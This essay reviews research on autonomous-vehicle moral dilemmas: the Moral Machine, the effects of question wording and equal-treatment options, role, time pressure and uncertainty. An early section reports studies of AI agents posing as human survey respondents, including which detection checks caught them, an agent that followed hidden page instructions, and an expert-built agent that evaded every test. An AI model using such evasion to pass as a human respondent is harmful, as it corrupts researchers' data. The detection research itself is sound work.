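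In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object that a program can complete a survey from a link much more easily than it can stay undetected on a paid platform, where it would need an identity, an account history and a device that raise no suspicion. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is sound. Answering it requires measuring what happens on the platforms.

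Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first gave 12 tests for AI agents (programs that operate a web browser by themselves) to 211 people in person, a precaution that earlier audits lacked. More than 16% of these people failed some of the tests, so those tests would have wrongly flagged many human respondents on any platform. The team kept the five tests that detected commercial AI agents and that almost everyone in the in-person group passed. Only 2.4% of that group failed any of the five, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk. Rates on the other five platforms ranged from about 9% to 20%. Some of those who failed online may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

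Two other estimates differ widely, but both are highest for Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for repeatedly copying and pasting text or admitting that they used a language model. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study that flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for that study and supplied its detection tool, which Westwood says outsiders can't examine. The study's lead author thinks the flagged responses came mostly from old-fashioned scripts, because they were much worse than what a modern chatbot produces.

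Language models of this kind did not exist when the Moral Machine collected its data, so they can't have contaminated it. The same design would be more exposed today, because anyone could open the website without an account. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey shared openly online in September 2025, for which the researchers expected about 60 responses. They received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total rose to 2,334, and most of the responses were apparently written by AI.

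### Why contamination can bias a result

Westwood argues that language models are worse than careless people as survey respondents because their errors are consistently in one direction. He gave a model an experiment in which respondents are asked whether the United States should strike a country developing nuclear weapons, and the country is described as either a democracy or a non-democracy. In an earlier replication with people, 50% supported striking a non-democracy and 41% a democracy. The model supported the strikes 57% and 23% of the time, which widened the gap from 9 points to 34. In most trials, the model could also guess what the experiment was testing.

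Contamination could distort a moral survey in the same way. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After they removed the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Without the detection tests, an analyst might have reported that Mechanical Turk workers have unusually permissive ethics.

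A small number of fake respondents can be enough to manipulate a close survey. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 would have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election, whose samples averaged about 1,600 people. A survey about a traffic rule that divides people almost evenly would be just as easy to manipulate if someone cared enough to get past the platform's defences.

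### Defences, and why moral dilemmas are hard to defend

*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) ran nine AI agents through a survey 40 times each and compared them with 3,242 people. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught all nine. Pasting text exposed some of the commercial agents. Agents built from freely available parts never pasted text, but they followed an instruction hidden in the page where a person wouldn't see it. Written answers separated agents from people far better than timing or ratings did.

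Surveys that copy the Moral Machine's format collect no written answers to check, because respondents only click on pictures. They also can't use Zhang and colleagues' most effective test, which looks for text that arrives too fast, too evenly or with too few keystrokes. Asking each respondent to explain one choice in a sentence would supply the missing evidence. It would also make the survey longer and put off some honest people, especially those who find writing difficult, so it has some of the same drawbacks as an attention check.

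Checking the text alone is not enough to detect AI-assisted answers. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that existing detectors did little better than chance against agents that imitate a whole person, and that combining several behavioural clues worked better.

Attempts to prevent AI use have had mixed results. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged 4 of 50 people for suspected AI use in their ordinary survey and none of the 50 they had asked not to use AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use of language models fell to about 27.5%, but workers were apparently no more engaged, and 29.4% of responses were now useless for other reasons, such as answering "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation.

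The cost of running agents may deter some people from using them to earn survey fees. Zhang and colleagues had independent experts build agents to beat their tests. The tests caught all six agents whose builders had not seen the survey. A seventh, built with full knowledge of the tests and repeated practice, went undetected every time, but it lost money because it cost $6.23 per survey to run and the survey paid $1. This deterrent may not last, because Rilla and colleagues' free agents cost only electricity to run once someone owns the computer, and they used models already well behind the best ones in early 2026. Cost also does little to deter someone who wants to change the result rather than collect the fee.

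### Replacing respondents on purpose

Some researchers deliberately use language models in place of respondents, a practice known as silicon sampling. They describe a person to the model, ask it to answer as that person would, and repeat this for thousands of descriptions. This is cheap and harms nobody's data as long as the researchers disclose it, but the answers may be less varied than those of real people.

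There is little direct evidence about traffic dilemmas, but paid surveys in which AI answers accidentally replaced human ones point the same way. When Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle personal data, the suspected AI answers covered more themes than the human ones (a median of four against one) but were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.35, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Respondents wanted their data deleted in 11% of the suspected AI answers and 30% of the human ones. Westwood's model never agreed with two of the statements on a scale that measures the wish to cause chaos, whichever persona it was given. He attributes this partly to its safety training. A model with similar training might, in every persona, refuse to favour the rich over the homeless, even though some real people do favour the rich.

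Lost variety matters even if the simulated answers match the majority view. Suppose 75% of people would spare a child and 25% would spare an elderly man. If a model chooses the child in all of 1,000 simulated interviews, its data show no disagreement, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. Running 10,000 more interviews with the same model would add no information about the 25% who disagree.

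Simulated answers are especially unsuitable for checking another language model. If the real human figure is 75% and two models trained on similar text both produce 95%, they agree with each other but are both wrong by 20 percentage points. Even a partly simulated sample hides some of this error. If 40% of the supposedly human answers come from such a model, the human reference rises to 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 95% = 83%, and the tested model appears to be off by only 12 points.

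## Does the form of the question change the answer?

Attentive, sincere people can still give very different answers when a survey offers different options. The Moral Machine never let visitors answer that a car should ignore a victim's age or gender, so its figures for those preferences could reflect views people hold or only the choices they were forced to make. Bigman and Gray suspected that the forced choice produced these results, and the evidence supports them on most personal features. The evidence on age is less clear, because the share of people who want a car to ignore it ranges from 41% to 77% depending on how researchers ask the question.

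### Adding an option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray's main study replaced the Moral Machine's drawings with eight questions about general policy, one for each of the Moral Machine's factors except species. They randomly assigned respondents to a forced choice over which group AVs should kill or to a version that also allowed equal treatment. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) gives the study's supplementary figures for age and number, which appear here with the result for gender.

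| Question | Forced choice | With an equal-treatment option |
|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% save women | 97.9% treat equally |
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% save children | 77.3% treat equally, 22.2% save children, 0.5% save the elderly |
| More lives or fewer | 99.6% save more | 39.7% treat equally, 60.0% save more, 0.3% save fewer |

When people could choose equal treatment, at most 2.1% wanted a car to favour either gender. People given the forced version should hold much the same views, so nearly all of those who picked women were probably giving a second choice. Equal treatment was the most common answer to all eight questions except the one about number.

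Bigman and Gray's forced-choice results match the Moral Machine's in direction but differ greatly in size, although Bigman and Gray call the match close. The Moral Machine's AMCE for gender is 0.12, which means that visitors spared women in about 56% of choices between women and men, compared with 87.7% in Bigman and Gray's survey. The website's drawings gave visitors other reasons to choose. Someone who didn't care about gender could look at who was crossing legally, or always let the car stay on course. In Bigman and Gray's question, the victims' gender was the only difference between the options, so even a slight preference for women was enough to make someone choose a rule that always saves them. Adding a third option to the website could not have changed nearly as many choices about gender as it did in their survey.

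Awad and colleagues make a related defence in their reply. Visitors who thought that cars should be blind to age could have ignored age when choosing, and if millions had done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero. This is correct, but it would have been hard to do when age was the obvious difference between the two groups, because visitors would have had to find some other rule for each picture. Many people who want a car to ignore age might still use age to break a tie when the website requires a choice.

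Bigman and Gray also asked 993 Americans which of two AVs they would allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were at risk and whether the car had to swerve, while the other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. The car that ignored personal features received 89.9% of the votes. But this question is a forced choice too, between two sets of features. A respondent who wants to protect children but strongly objects to gender discrimination has to reject the whole second set, so the result is strong evidence against using the full list of features but weak evidence about age.

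Their best argument may be a thought experiment. If the Moral Machine had made visitors choose between sparing black and white pedestrians, the results might well have revealed a racial bias. That would not mean people want autonomous vehicles to consider race when deciding whom to spare.

### The missing word "kill"

Awad and colleagues rightly point out a flaw in the equal-treatment option. Both unequal options mention killing and the equal one does not, so a hurried respondent could take it to mean that nobody dies. They offer an alternative description that they consider just as valid: "the self-driving car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They expect this wording to be less attractive, and it surely would be, but it wrongly sounds as if both groups die.

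Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a further study of 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Most people still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%), status (84.7%) and age (61.1%). But most now preferred it to spare people who obeyed the law (53.1%) and to save more lives (81.6%).

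On half of the questions, support for the equal option was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the main study. Awad and colleagues attribute this to the wording. However, Bigman and Gray recruited the main samples through Prolific in two countries in April 2019, and recruited the people who saw the new wording through Mechanical Turk in July. They did not assign the wordings at random, so part of the drop may come from differences between the two groups of respondents.

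I still think wording explains much of it. "Treat the lives of many and few equally" could mean that the car should ignore the numbers, or that every life should count the same, which is the usual argument for saving the larger group. Telling the car not to consider the feature rules out the second reading. That may be why the equal option lost 22 points on numbers but only 5 on gender, where this ambiguity doesn't arise.

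### Sliders that started from earlier choices

The 585,531 Moral Machine users in Awad and colleagues' reply could open a page of nine sliders after making 13 decisions. The slider for age had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. Users could choose equal treatment by setting a slider to its midpoint, without reading any loaded words.

Four preferences remained strong on the slider: for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and pedestrians who cross legally over those who don't. The midpoint was not the most common setting for any of these, but it was for gender, fitness, staying on course and sparing pedestrians over passengers, all of which had shown weak effects in the main data. Only social status changed clearly, from an AMCE of 0.35 in favour of high-status characters in visitors' choices to a mostly equal treatment on the slider. Awad and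 colleagues interpret the earlier preference as an implicit bias that users would probably be unhappy to see a car act on.

The sliders' starting positions weaken these results as an answer to Bigman and Gray. The website started each slider at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices the user had just made, rather than at the midpoint. A visitor who had spared the young would find the age slider already towards the young, and would have to move it to ask for equal treatment. In their 2024 chapter, Paulo and colleagues suggest that a commitment and consistency bias, a reluctance to contradict one's own earlier decisions, may have influenced the settings. They add that the team had not designed the sliders to test an equality option.

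The estimates must also have been noisy. If the starting position for age depended only on a session's two scenarios about age, a visitor who chose at random would have a one in four chance of sparing the young both times, and the same chance of sparing the elderly both times. Half of such visitors would then start at one end of the scale or the other.

More than 99% of the users moved at least one slider, and the pattern was the same when Awad and colleagues looked only at people who had moved the slider in question. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on users who clicked through the page without touching anything, but it could still reflect anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting value. Someone who dragged a slider from the far end to two thirds of the way along would be included in the restricted data, but may have stopped there only because of where it began. The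 restriction also excludes people who left a slider alone, many of them perhaps because they agreed with its starting position. The number of people who moved a given slider ranged from 190,862 to 581,496, so on at least one of the nine questions about two thirds left the slider alone.

Anchoring of this kind pulls people towards the choices they have already made, so the sliders are strong evidence only where they disagree with the forced choices. The result for status is convincing because users had to move the sliders away from their earlier choices to produce it. The result for age is weak evidence because anchoring favoured it by an unknown amount. The website could have measured this bias by starting a random half of the sliders at the midpoint, or by showing some visitors the sliders before any scenarios.

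Another problem is that the midpoint had no label. A user could choose it because they wanted equal treatment, had no opinion, or thought the feature hardly mattered.

### What an impartial car would do

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that a car cannot follow an instruction to treat people equally unless equal treatment is defined. Their argument meant revising the equal-treatment option, which Bigman himself had introduced. In their example, a car is heading for a woman, who will survive only if it swerves and kills a man. Equal treatment might require the car to give both the same chance of survival, or only to ignore their gender.

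Paulo and colleagues call ignoring the victims' personal characteristics impartiality. They take the idea from the philosopher Bernard Gert, for whom a choice is impartial if it isn't influenced by a certain kind of consideration. Impartiality in this sense only rules out certain reasons for a choice, so it doesn't settle whom the car should hit. A programmer has to add a decision rule, such as staying on course, choosing at random, alternating between staying and swerving from one crash to the next, or always swerving right. All of these rules ignore gender, but if the car always stays on course, the woman in its path has no chance of being spared, which few people would call equal treatment.

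Another of their cases shows that the rules can lead to very different outcomes. A car is about to hit a mother and her child. If it stays on course, both die. If it swerves left, it kills the child, and if it swerves right, it kills the mother.

- Staying on course kills two people when the car could have saved one.
- Choosing at random among all three actions still kills both of them a third of the time.
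- Saving as many lives as possible tells the car to swerve but not which way.
- Choosing at random between the two swerves always saves one person and ignores age.

A respondent who ticks "treat equally" might accept any of these rules or reject all but one of them.

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that some people use impartiality in a broader sense, which allows decisions to depend on morally relevant differences. Someone could then call it impartial to save a doctor before a criminal because doctors do more for society. This would reopen the dispute, because people would have to agree on which differences are relevant. The narrow definition avoids that, but it also rules out some distinctions that many people care about, such as whether a pedestrian caused the danger by crossing illegally.

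They tested the rules on 102 people recruited in November 2023. Each person judged three dilemmas, which set a child against an elderly person, a doctor against a homeless person, and a man against a woman. Each dilemma came in three versions. Two of the options named the person to kill and were the same in every version. The impartial option was to stay on course in one version, to choose at random in another and to alternate in the last. The options to alternate explicitly mentioned the killing, which meets the objection to Bigman and Gray's original wording.

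Participants chose the impartial option in 68% of the 918 answers. They chose it in 90% of answers about gender, 74% of those about status and 41% of those about age. Acceptance also varied by rule, from 76% for staying on course to 67% for random choice and 61% for alternation.

No question asked participants to choose between staying on course and random choice, so the evidence that they preferred inaction is indirect. Participants chose the impartial option over the discriminating ones more often when it took the form of inaction. The instructions also warned them that the options might look similar but were not identical. This warning helps people read carefully, but it may also encourage them to answer each version differently.

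Paulo and colleagues suggest that staying on course appeals to people because it involves no deliberate decision to kill. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite a survey in which participants also wanted an AV to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this led to the best outcome.

The Moral Machine's visitors behaved differently. Their overall AMCE for staying on course was 0.06. If three quarters of them had stayed on course whenever the two groups differed in age, gender, fitness or status, staying would have led swerving by at least 50 percentage points in those scenarios, which made up eight of the 13 in a session. The overall AMCE would then have been about 0.3 or more, unless visitors had preferred to swerve in the other scenarios. People may approve of inaction as a policy but not follow it when they can see who is about to die.

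### Leaving the choice to chance

Random choice gives every potential victim the same chance, so it fits more meanings of "equal" than inaction does. Paulo and colleagues report that De Freitas and Cikara, in *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage* (2021), found that people are outraged by a car that deliberately kills members of one social group, even a group they don't favour, and less outraged by a car that chooses its victims at random. Paulo and colleagues doubt that people find random choice attractive in itself, and suggest that they like it because it is impartial. If so, a car that always stays on course should cause about as little outrage as one that chooses at random, which would be easy to test.

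A choice between one victim and two is a harder test of support for random choice, because a fair draw kills 1.5 people per crash on average, while always hitting the smaller group kills one. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, put this case to 389 Americans who had passed their attention checks. An empty AV had to kill either one pedestrian on one pavement or two on the other, or let a random draw decide. Most respondents (67.6%) chose to kill the one pedestrian, while 30.6% preferred the random draw.

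In Bigman and Gray's data, 39.7% of respondents wanted to treat the many and the few equally. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair pointed out that if equal treatment means a random draw, the car will kill the larger group about half the time, and almost nobody says they want to save fewer people. They thought respondents might drop the equal option once they understood this. But when Bodenschatz and colleagues told respondents exactly what the draw involved, nearly a third still chose it. Some of Bigman and Gray's respondents may therefore have wanted a random draw.

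Bodenschatz and colleagues also ran an experiment with real losses. Students at a German university earned an average of €8.70 each on a tedious task. Some of them then chose whether one other participant or two would lose their earnings, or let a computer pick between these outcomes at random. Of the 52 students who made a hypothetical decision, 34.6% chose the random draw, compared with 46% of the 50 who decided over real money. Bodenschatz and colleagues conclude that real consequences make random choice more attractive, but the 11-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Losing an hour's wages is also far less serious than a fatal crash.

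To check whether people choose a draw just to avoid responsibility, the team asked another 72 students to divide 100 points among three deciders according to how moral their choices were. Exactly half gave the most points to the person who had used the draw, and 45.8% to the person who had taken one participant's earnings to spare two. This shows that many people consider a random draw morally respectable. It is weaker evidence about why people chose it, because the students doing the rating had not made the decision themselves.

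More people support a random draw when it is unclear which outcome is better. Bodenschatz and colleagues gave 372 other Americans a hospital case in which an algorithm could send the only available specialist to a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance, and 51.1% wanted the algorithm to choose at random. The case resembles a dilemma about personal features more than one about numbers, and the result fits the finding that people are more willing to ignore who the victims are than how many there are.

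People can answer differently when asked what they prefer and what they think is right. *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?* reports a survey of 330 people in which slightly more preferred decisions based on ethical rules, but respondents rated random decisions as the most just and morally right. A dataset of people's preferences would therefore support a different car design from a dataset of what they think is right. Bodenschatz (2025), in *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, considers random choice for another reason, as a compromise between the AVs that people approve of in general and the ones they would buy themselves.

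### Which preferences survive

The table compares three formats. Bigman and Gray's figures are from the reworded version, in which the third option mentioned killing.

| Preference | Moral Machine AMCE | Chose to ignore the feature (Bigman and Gray) | Slider settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lives | 0.51 | 17.9% | Favour more lives |
| The young | 0.49 | 61.1% | Favour the young |
| The law-abiding | 0.35 | Less than half | Favour the law-abiding |
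| High status | 0.35 | 84.7% | Mostly equal |
| The fit | 0.16 | 88.8% | Mostly equal |
| Women | 0.12 | 92.6% | Mostly equal |

Most people prefer to save more lives in every format, although the share falls to 60% with the vaguest wording. The preference for humans over animals holds on the sliders, but Bigman and Gray did not test it. Preferences by gender, fitness and status largely disappear when people can reject them. Status is the clearest example of how forced choices can mislead. Its AMCE is the same as the one for obeying the law, so an engineer could not tell from the main Moral Machine results that people keep the preference about the law but reject the one about status when given the option.

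Age depends on the format more than any other feature. As the alternative to saving the young became more concrete, fewer people chose it:

| Alternative to saving the young | Chose the alternative | Saved the young |
|---|---|---|
| None except saving the elderly (Bigman and Gray) | 3.9% | 96.1% |
| "Treat equally" (Bigman and Gray) | 77.3% | 22.2% |
| Decide without considering age (Bigman and Gray) | 61.1% | 38.8% |
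| Stay on course, draw at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 41.2% | 58.8% |

The last row comes from only 102 people, but its margin of error is at most about ten points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why it differs from the row above. A newspaper could report either majority as what the public wants. A regulator who saw only one of these surveys could not tell that another wording reverses the result.

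Awad and colleagues leave open whether the formats tap a single stable set of preferences or different parts of views that people have not yet settled. Stable preferences can explain more of the differences than one might expect. Suppose that people rank the three options on age as follows:

- 73.9% put equal treatment first, then saving children, then saving the elderly
- 22.2% put saving children first
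- 3.4% put equal treatment first, then saving the elderly, then saving children
- 0.5% put saving the elderly first

In Bigman and Gray's main study, 77.3% chose equal treatment when all three options were available, and 96.1% chose to save children when equal treatment was not an option. These results can occur without anyone changing their mind. Similarly, someone could rank staying on course above saving a child, and saving a child above alternating, and so accept one impartial rule and reject another without being inconsistent.

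A fixed ranking is harder to reconcile with answers that change when the wording changes but the rule doesn't. Telling a car to treat the old and the young equally is close to telling it to decide without considering their age, but support for the two instructions differed by 16 points. This suggests that some people have no settled view on age, but the respondents differed too, so a study would have to give each wording to a random half of one sample to be sure. I suspect most people have a stable objection to cars that discriminate by gender or status, but on age many are torn between that objection and a wish to protect children, so the wording sways their answers.

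The difference between a first and a second choice matters for a model trained on such data, because a forced-choice dataset contains no click that means "ignore age". The model cannot learn that answer however many clicks it receives, and it will learn to favour the young even from people who would have rejected that rule if they could. Adding a vague option to treat people equally would capture their objection but would not specify where the car should steer. A survey that engineers could use would have to offer complete rules, state who dies under each one, and randomly vary the wording to measure its effect on the results.

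## Do answers to simple dilemmas carry over to real traffic?

A survey could offer complete rules in neutral words and still describe a crash that hardly ever happens. In the Moral Machine's drawings, everyone's identity and who will die are certain, and the car can't brake in time. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that such certainty is technologically unrealistic, and say they needed it to keep the project manageable. Respondents also have nothing at stake and unlimited time to think. Most driving involves no crash, only decisions such as whether to stop at a yellow light. Researchers have added these missing features of real traffic a few at a time, and some change people's answers much more than others.

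### Approving of a car and buying it

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) asked people what they would buy as well as what they thought was right, so that respondents' own interests came into play. They ran six online surveys in 2015, with 1,928 Americans in total. In one survey, 76% of 182 people said it would be more moral for an AV to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, 23% of 451 people approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

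They were much less willing to buy such a car. Another 259 people rated how likely they would be to buy different AVs, on a scale up to 100. When they imagined riding with a family member, the median rating was 50 for an AV that protects its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that minimises deaths. Among 393 others, the median rating was 59 for an AV not subject to government rules on sacrificing passengers and 21 for one that was.

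Bonnefon and his co-authors conclude that regulation might cause more deaths than it prevents by delaying the adoption of safer cars. If AVs prevented 1,000 deaths a year and a rule requiring them to minimise casualties prevented another 10, a four-day delay in adoption would lead to about 11 deaths, more than the rule would prevent in a year.

The argument depends on the purchase ratings, which are weak evidence about sales. Nobody could buy such a car in 2015, and the researchers warn that early attitudes to a new public issue may not last. The survey also asked people to picture their own death just before they rated the car, which would not happen in a real purchase.

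The two sets of answers do not contradict each other, because someone can support a tax and still prefer not to pay it. But a car using a model fitted to the moral ratings would sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians, while one using a model fitted to purchase intentions would protect the passenger much more.

### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

People can have a stake in autonomous vehicles without being customers. In the role experiments by Mayer and colleagues, 1,390 participants answered as passengers, pedestrians or observers. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues used the same three roles in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to show 184 people the scene from the viewpoint of the person whose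 role they took.

| Study | People | Who was at risk | Difference between roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues, four experiments | 1,390 | One person against one to ten others | Effect size *w* of 0.22 to 0.26 between passengers and pedestrians |
| Frank and colleagues, first online study | 609 | One passenger or one pedestrian | 32.4% of "passengers" and 22.8% of "pedestrians" sacrificed the pedestrian |
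| Frank and colleagues, laboratory study | 128 | One to four people on each side | "Passengers" had 2.87 times the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians |
| Kallioinen and colleagues, car near a cliff | 184 | Two occupants or two pedestrians | "Pedestrians" had 3.6 times the odds of preferring to endanger the occupants |

By convention, a *w* of 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. Mayer and colleagues calculated *w* from all the answers, including those of observers, who were not part of the comparison. Counting only passengers and pedestrians would raise the figure for their first experiment from 0.26 to about 0.32.

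People answering as a passenger do not always put themselves first. In Mayer and colleagues' experiments, most wanted the car to sacrifice them if that would save two or more pedestrians. In the first online study by Frank and colleagues, most spared the pedestrian even when only one life was at stake on each side.

The role respondents imagine themselves in matters most when their own life is clearly at risk. Kallioinen and colleagues found that role had no significant effect on whether people thought a car should endanger a child or two adults, or people on the pavement or on the road. In a second, online study with 368 people, some answers even ran against self-interest. Those who pictured themselves in the path of a human driver accepted a swerve into one bystander only if it would save at least three people, while those in the other roles accepted it to save two.

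Asking only observers doesn't solve the problem, because their answers don't consistently fall midway between those of passengers and pedestrians. In Kallioinen and colleagues' cliff scenario, observers sided with the pedestrians, while in Frank and colleagues' online studies they answered much like passengers. Frank and colleagues suggest this is because most of their respondents often travelled by car. In Mayer and colleagues' experiments, observers' answers were closer to those of pedestrians when extra pedestrians were at risk, but observers from an online panel were much closer to passengers when extra passengers were at risk. An observer's answer therefore depends on how many people are at risk on each side and perhaps on the observer's own travel habits.

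People might also have claimed to be more selfless than they are. Mayer and colleagues checked this with 1,380 new respondents, who imagined being a pedestrian whose death would save five passengers. A third of them answered directly whether the car should save them. The rest considered that statement together with one about their month of birth, such as "I was born in November or December", and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two or with both or neither. Nobody could tell from such a reply what an individual wanted, but the overall share can be recovered because about 15.8% of Germans are born in those months. If π is the share who want the car to save them, then

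share answering "both or neither" = π × 0.158 + (1 − π) × 0.842

An observed share of 56.8%, for example, would give a π of 40%. The researchers estimated 40.1% this way and 41.0% from the direct question, so people do not seem to have hidden their selfishness. The check can't show whether the 60% who offered to die would feel the same with a car coming towards them.

### From drawings to driving simulators

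A simulator comes closer to a real driving decision. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) argue that virtual reality puts people inside the situation and gives them much richer information than a written description. Their participants steered a virtual car towards one obstacle or another. Kallioinen and colleagues report that a simple model, which gives each possible victim a value, described these choices well. People were valued above animals, and the young above the old.

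Surveys find roughly the same thing. *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) later compared the methods directly. In the experiment, 85 people, mostly students, faced 20 dilemmas in a realistic 3D scene and 20 as text with simple symbols. Half wore a headset and had about four seconds to choose a lane, while the other half used an ordinary screen with no time limit. In every condition, participants spared children in about 90% of cases, elderly people in about 10% and women in about 60%.

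Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that the methods measure very similar things. The data rule out a reversal of the main preferences, but many smaller comparisons were inconclusive. Participants also always had a time limit when they used the headset, so the effects of the headset and the time limit could have cancelled out. More importantly, both versions forced participants to choose between two lanes and gave them no way to brake. The agreement between the versions shows that answers stay similar when the medium changes, which is a much easier test than whether they carry over to real traffic.

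Outside traffic, people's choices in a dilemma can differ greatly between text and virtual reality. *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man off a bridge would save several other people. Only 10% of the participants who read about it said they would push him, but 63.3% of those who faced it in virtual reality pushed him. The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* describes a smaller gap for the standard trolley problem, where 40 people chose to save the larger group 95% of the time in virtual reality and 76% of the time in text.

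Sütfeld and colleagues suggest two reasons why traffic dilemmas might be less sensitive. Philosophers designed the footbridge case so that a rule against killing conflicts with saving more lives, whereas in traffic dilemmas people mostly compare the victims. Driving is also more familiar to people than the situation in the footbridge case.

### Deciding in a few seconds

Real drivers in an emergency have less than four seconds to decide. Sütfeld and colleagues therefore gave a separate group of 93 people either about four seconds or between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds. The shorter limit weakened the effect of the victims' age by roughly a third and may have weakened the effect of gender. People still changed lanes about as often, so they weren't simply running out of time. They may have mistaken an adult for an elderly person, pressed the wrong button, or had to act before they finished weighing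 the options. The experiment couldn't separate these explanations.

Frank and colleagues found a different effect with longer time limits. In their first study, people sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time when they had five seconds to decide and 36.5% of the time when they had 30 seconds. The researchers think people quickly apply a moral rule against harming pedestrians, then relax it when they have time to think.

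Part of this gap may come from how the researchers selected the data. They excluded people who took more than seven seconds under the short limit and people who took less than seven seconds under the long one. Suppose the time limit doesn't affect anyone's choice, half of people naturally decide within seven seconds, and 20% of these quick deciders sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 40% of slow deciders. If everyone manages to answer under the short limit, that group averages 30%. Excluding the quick deciders from the other group leaves only the slow ones, who average 40%. The exclusions alone would then produce a ten-point gap and remove a quarter of the sample, which is about the share the researchers excluded.

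The assumption about quick deciders is plausible, because slower respondents were also more likely to sacrifice the pedestrian in two later online studies without short or long time limits. The laboratory study avoided the problem by repeating any dilemma that a participant had not answered in time. Its observers still sacrificed the pedestrians less often under the short limit (38.8%) than under the long one (49.6%). The effect is probably real but smaller than the first study suggests.

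Even if researchers could measure drivers' reflexes perfectly, it isn't clear that an AV should copy them. We excuse a driver who swerves the wrong way because nobody can think clearly in one second. An AV's designers don't have that excuse, because they have months to choose a rule, and copying the reflex would build the driver's mistakes into every car. Kallioinen and colleagues cite an experiment by Luzuriaga, Heras and Kunze in which people programming an AV were more willing to endanger its occupants to save pedestrians than people driving in a simulator were. The programming task more closely resembles writing a rule for AVs.

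The best argument for simulators is that people can think carefully about a dilemma and still misunderstand the situation. Someone who reads "the car swerves onto the pavement" may not picture the people standing there. But showing people the scene and then giving them time to think would solve this too. Simulators also don't show what people do when lives are at stake, since participants know that nobody will die.

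### When nobody knows who will be hurt

An AV's software has to compare estimated chances of collisions, some of them with people its cameras have not clearly identified. It rarely has to choose between two certain deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues note that their scenarios involved no uncertainty about the outcome. They ask whether an AV should avoid a motorcycle by hitting a wall, given that its passenger would be more likely to survive a crash than the motorcycle's rider.

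Suppose a car can brake in its lane, with a 20% chance of killing a child, or swerve, with a 30% chance of killing an adult. Someone who gives the child's life 1.4 times the weight of the adult's would want the car to brake, because 0.20 × 1.4 = 0.28 is less than 0.30. Someone who gives the child's life twice the weight would want the car to swerve, because 0.20 × 2 = 0.40 is more than 0.30. If they were shown a drawing in which either the child or the adult is certain to die, both people would click to save the child, so their answers wouldn't reveal this difference.

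Doubt about who is in the road also changes the result. If the camera data give only a 40% probability that the smaller figure is a child, that person's weight falls from 2 to 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4, and braking becomes the better option under the same moral view.

The Moral Machine provides some information about such weights because it sometimes sets one child against several adults. Using that information here would require assuming that people treat a 50% chance of two deaths like one certain death, and the data can't show whether they do.

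Small changes in danger can greatly change people's answers. Kallioinen and colleagues gave participants two versions of a choice between a car's two occupants and two pedestrians. When the car could avoid the pedestrians by hitting a parked van, the modelled chance that a participant preferred to endanger the occupants was 99%. When the alternative was driving off a cliff, it was 53%. The two versions would look the same in a dataset that recorded only who was at risk. Participants were also less confident in their answers to the cliff version, at 44 on a 100-point scale compared with 67 for the van version, so those answers probably reflect less settled views.

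People don't seem to want a car that simply minimises expected harm. In the survey reported in *How should autonomous cars drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues found that people wanted an AV to stay in its lane and brake, whatever the outcome. Preferences varied more when people knew the chances of a collision than when they didn't. The Moral Machine could not have recorded a preference for braking, because its cars had no working brakes.

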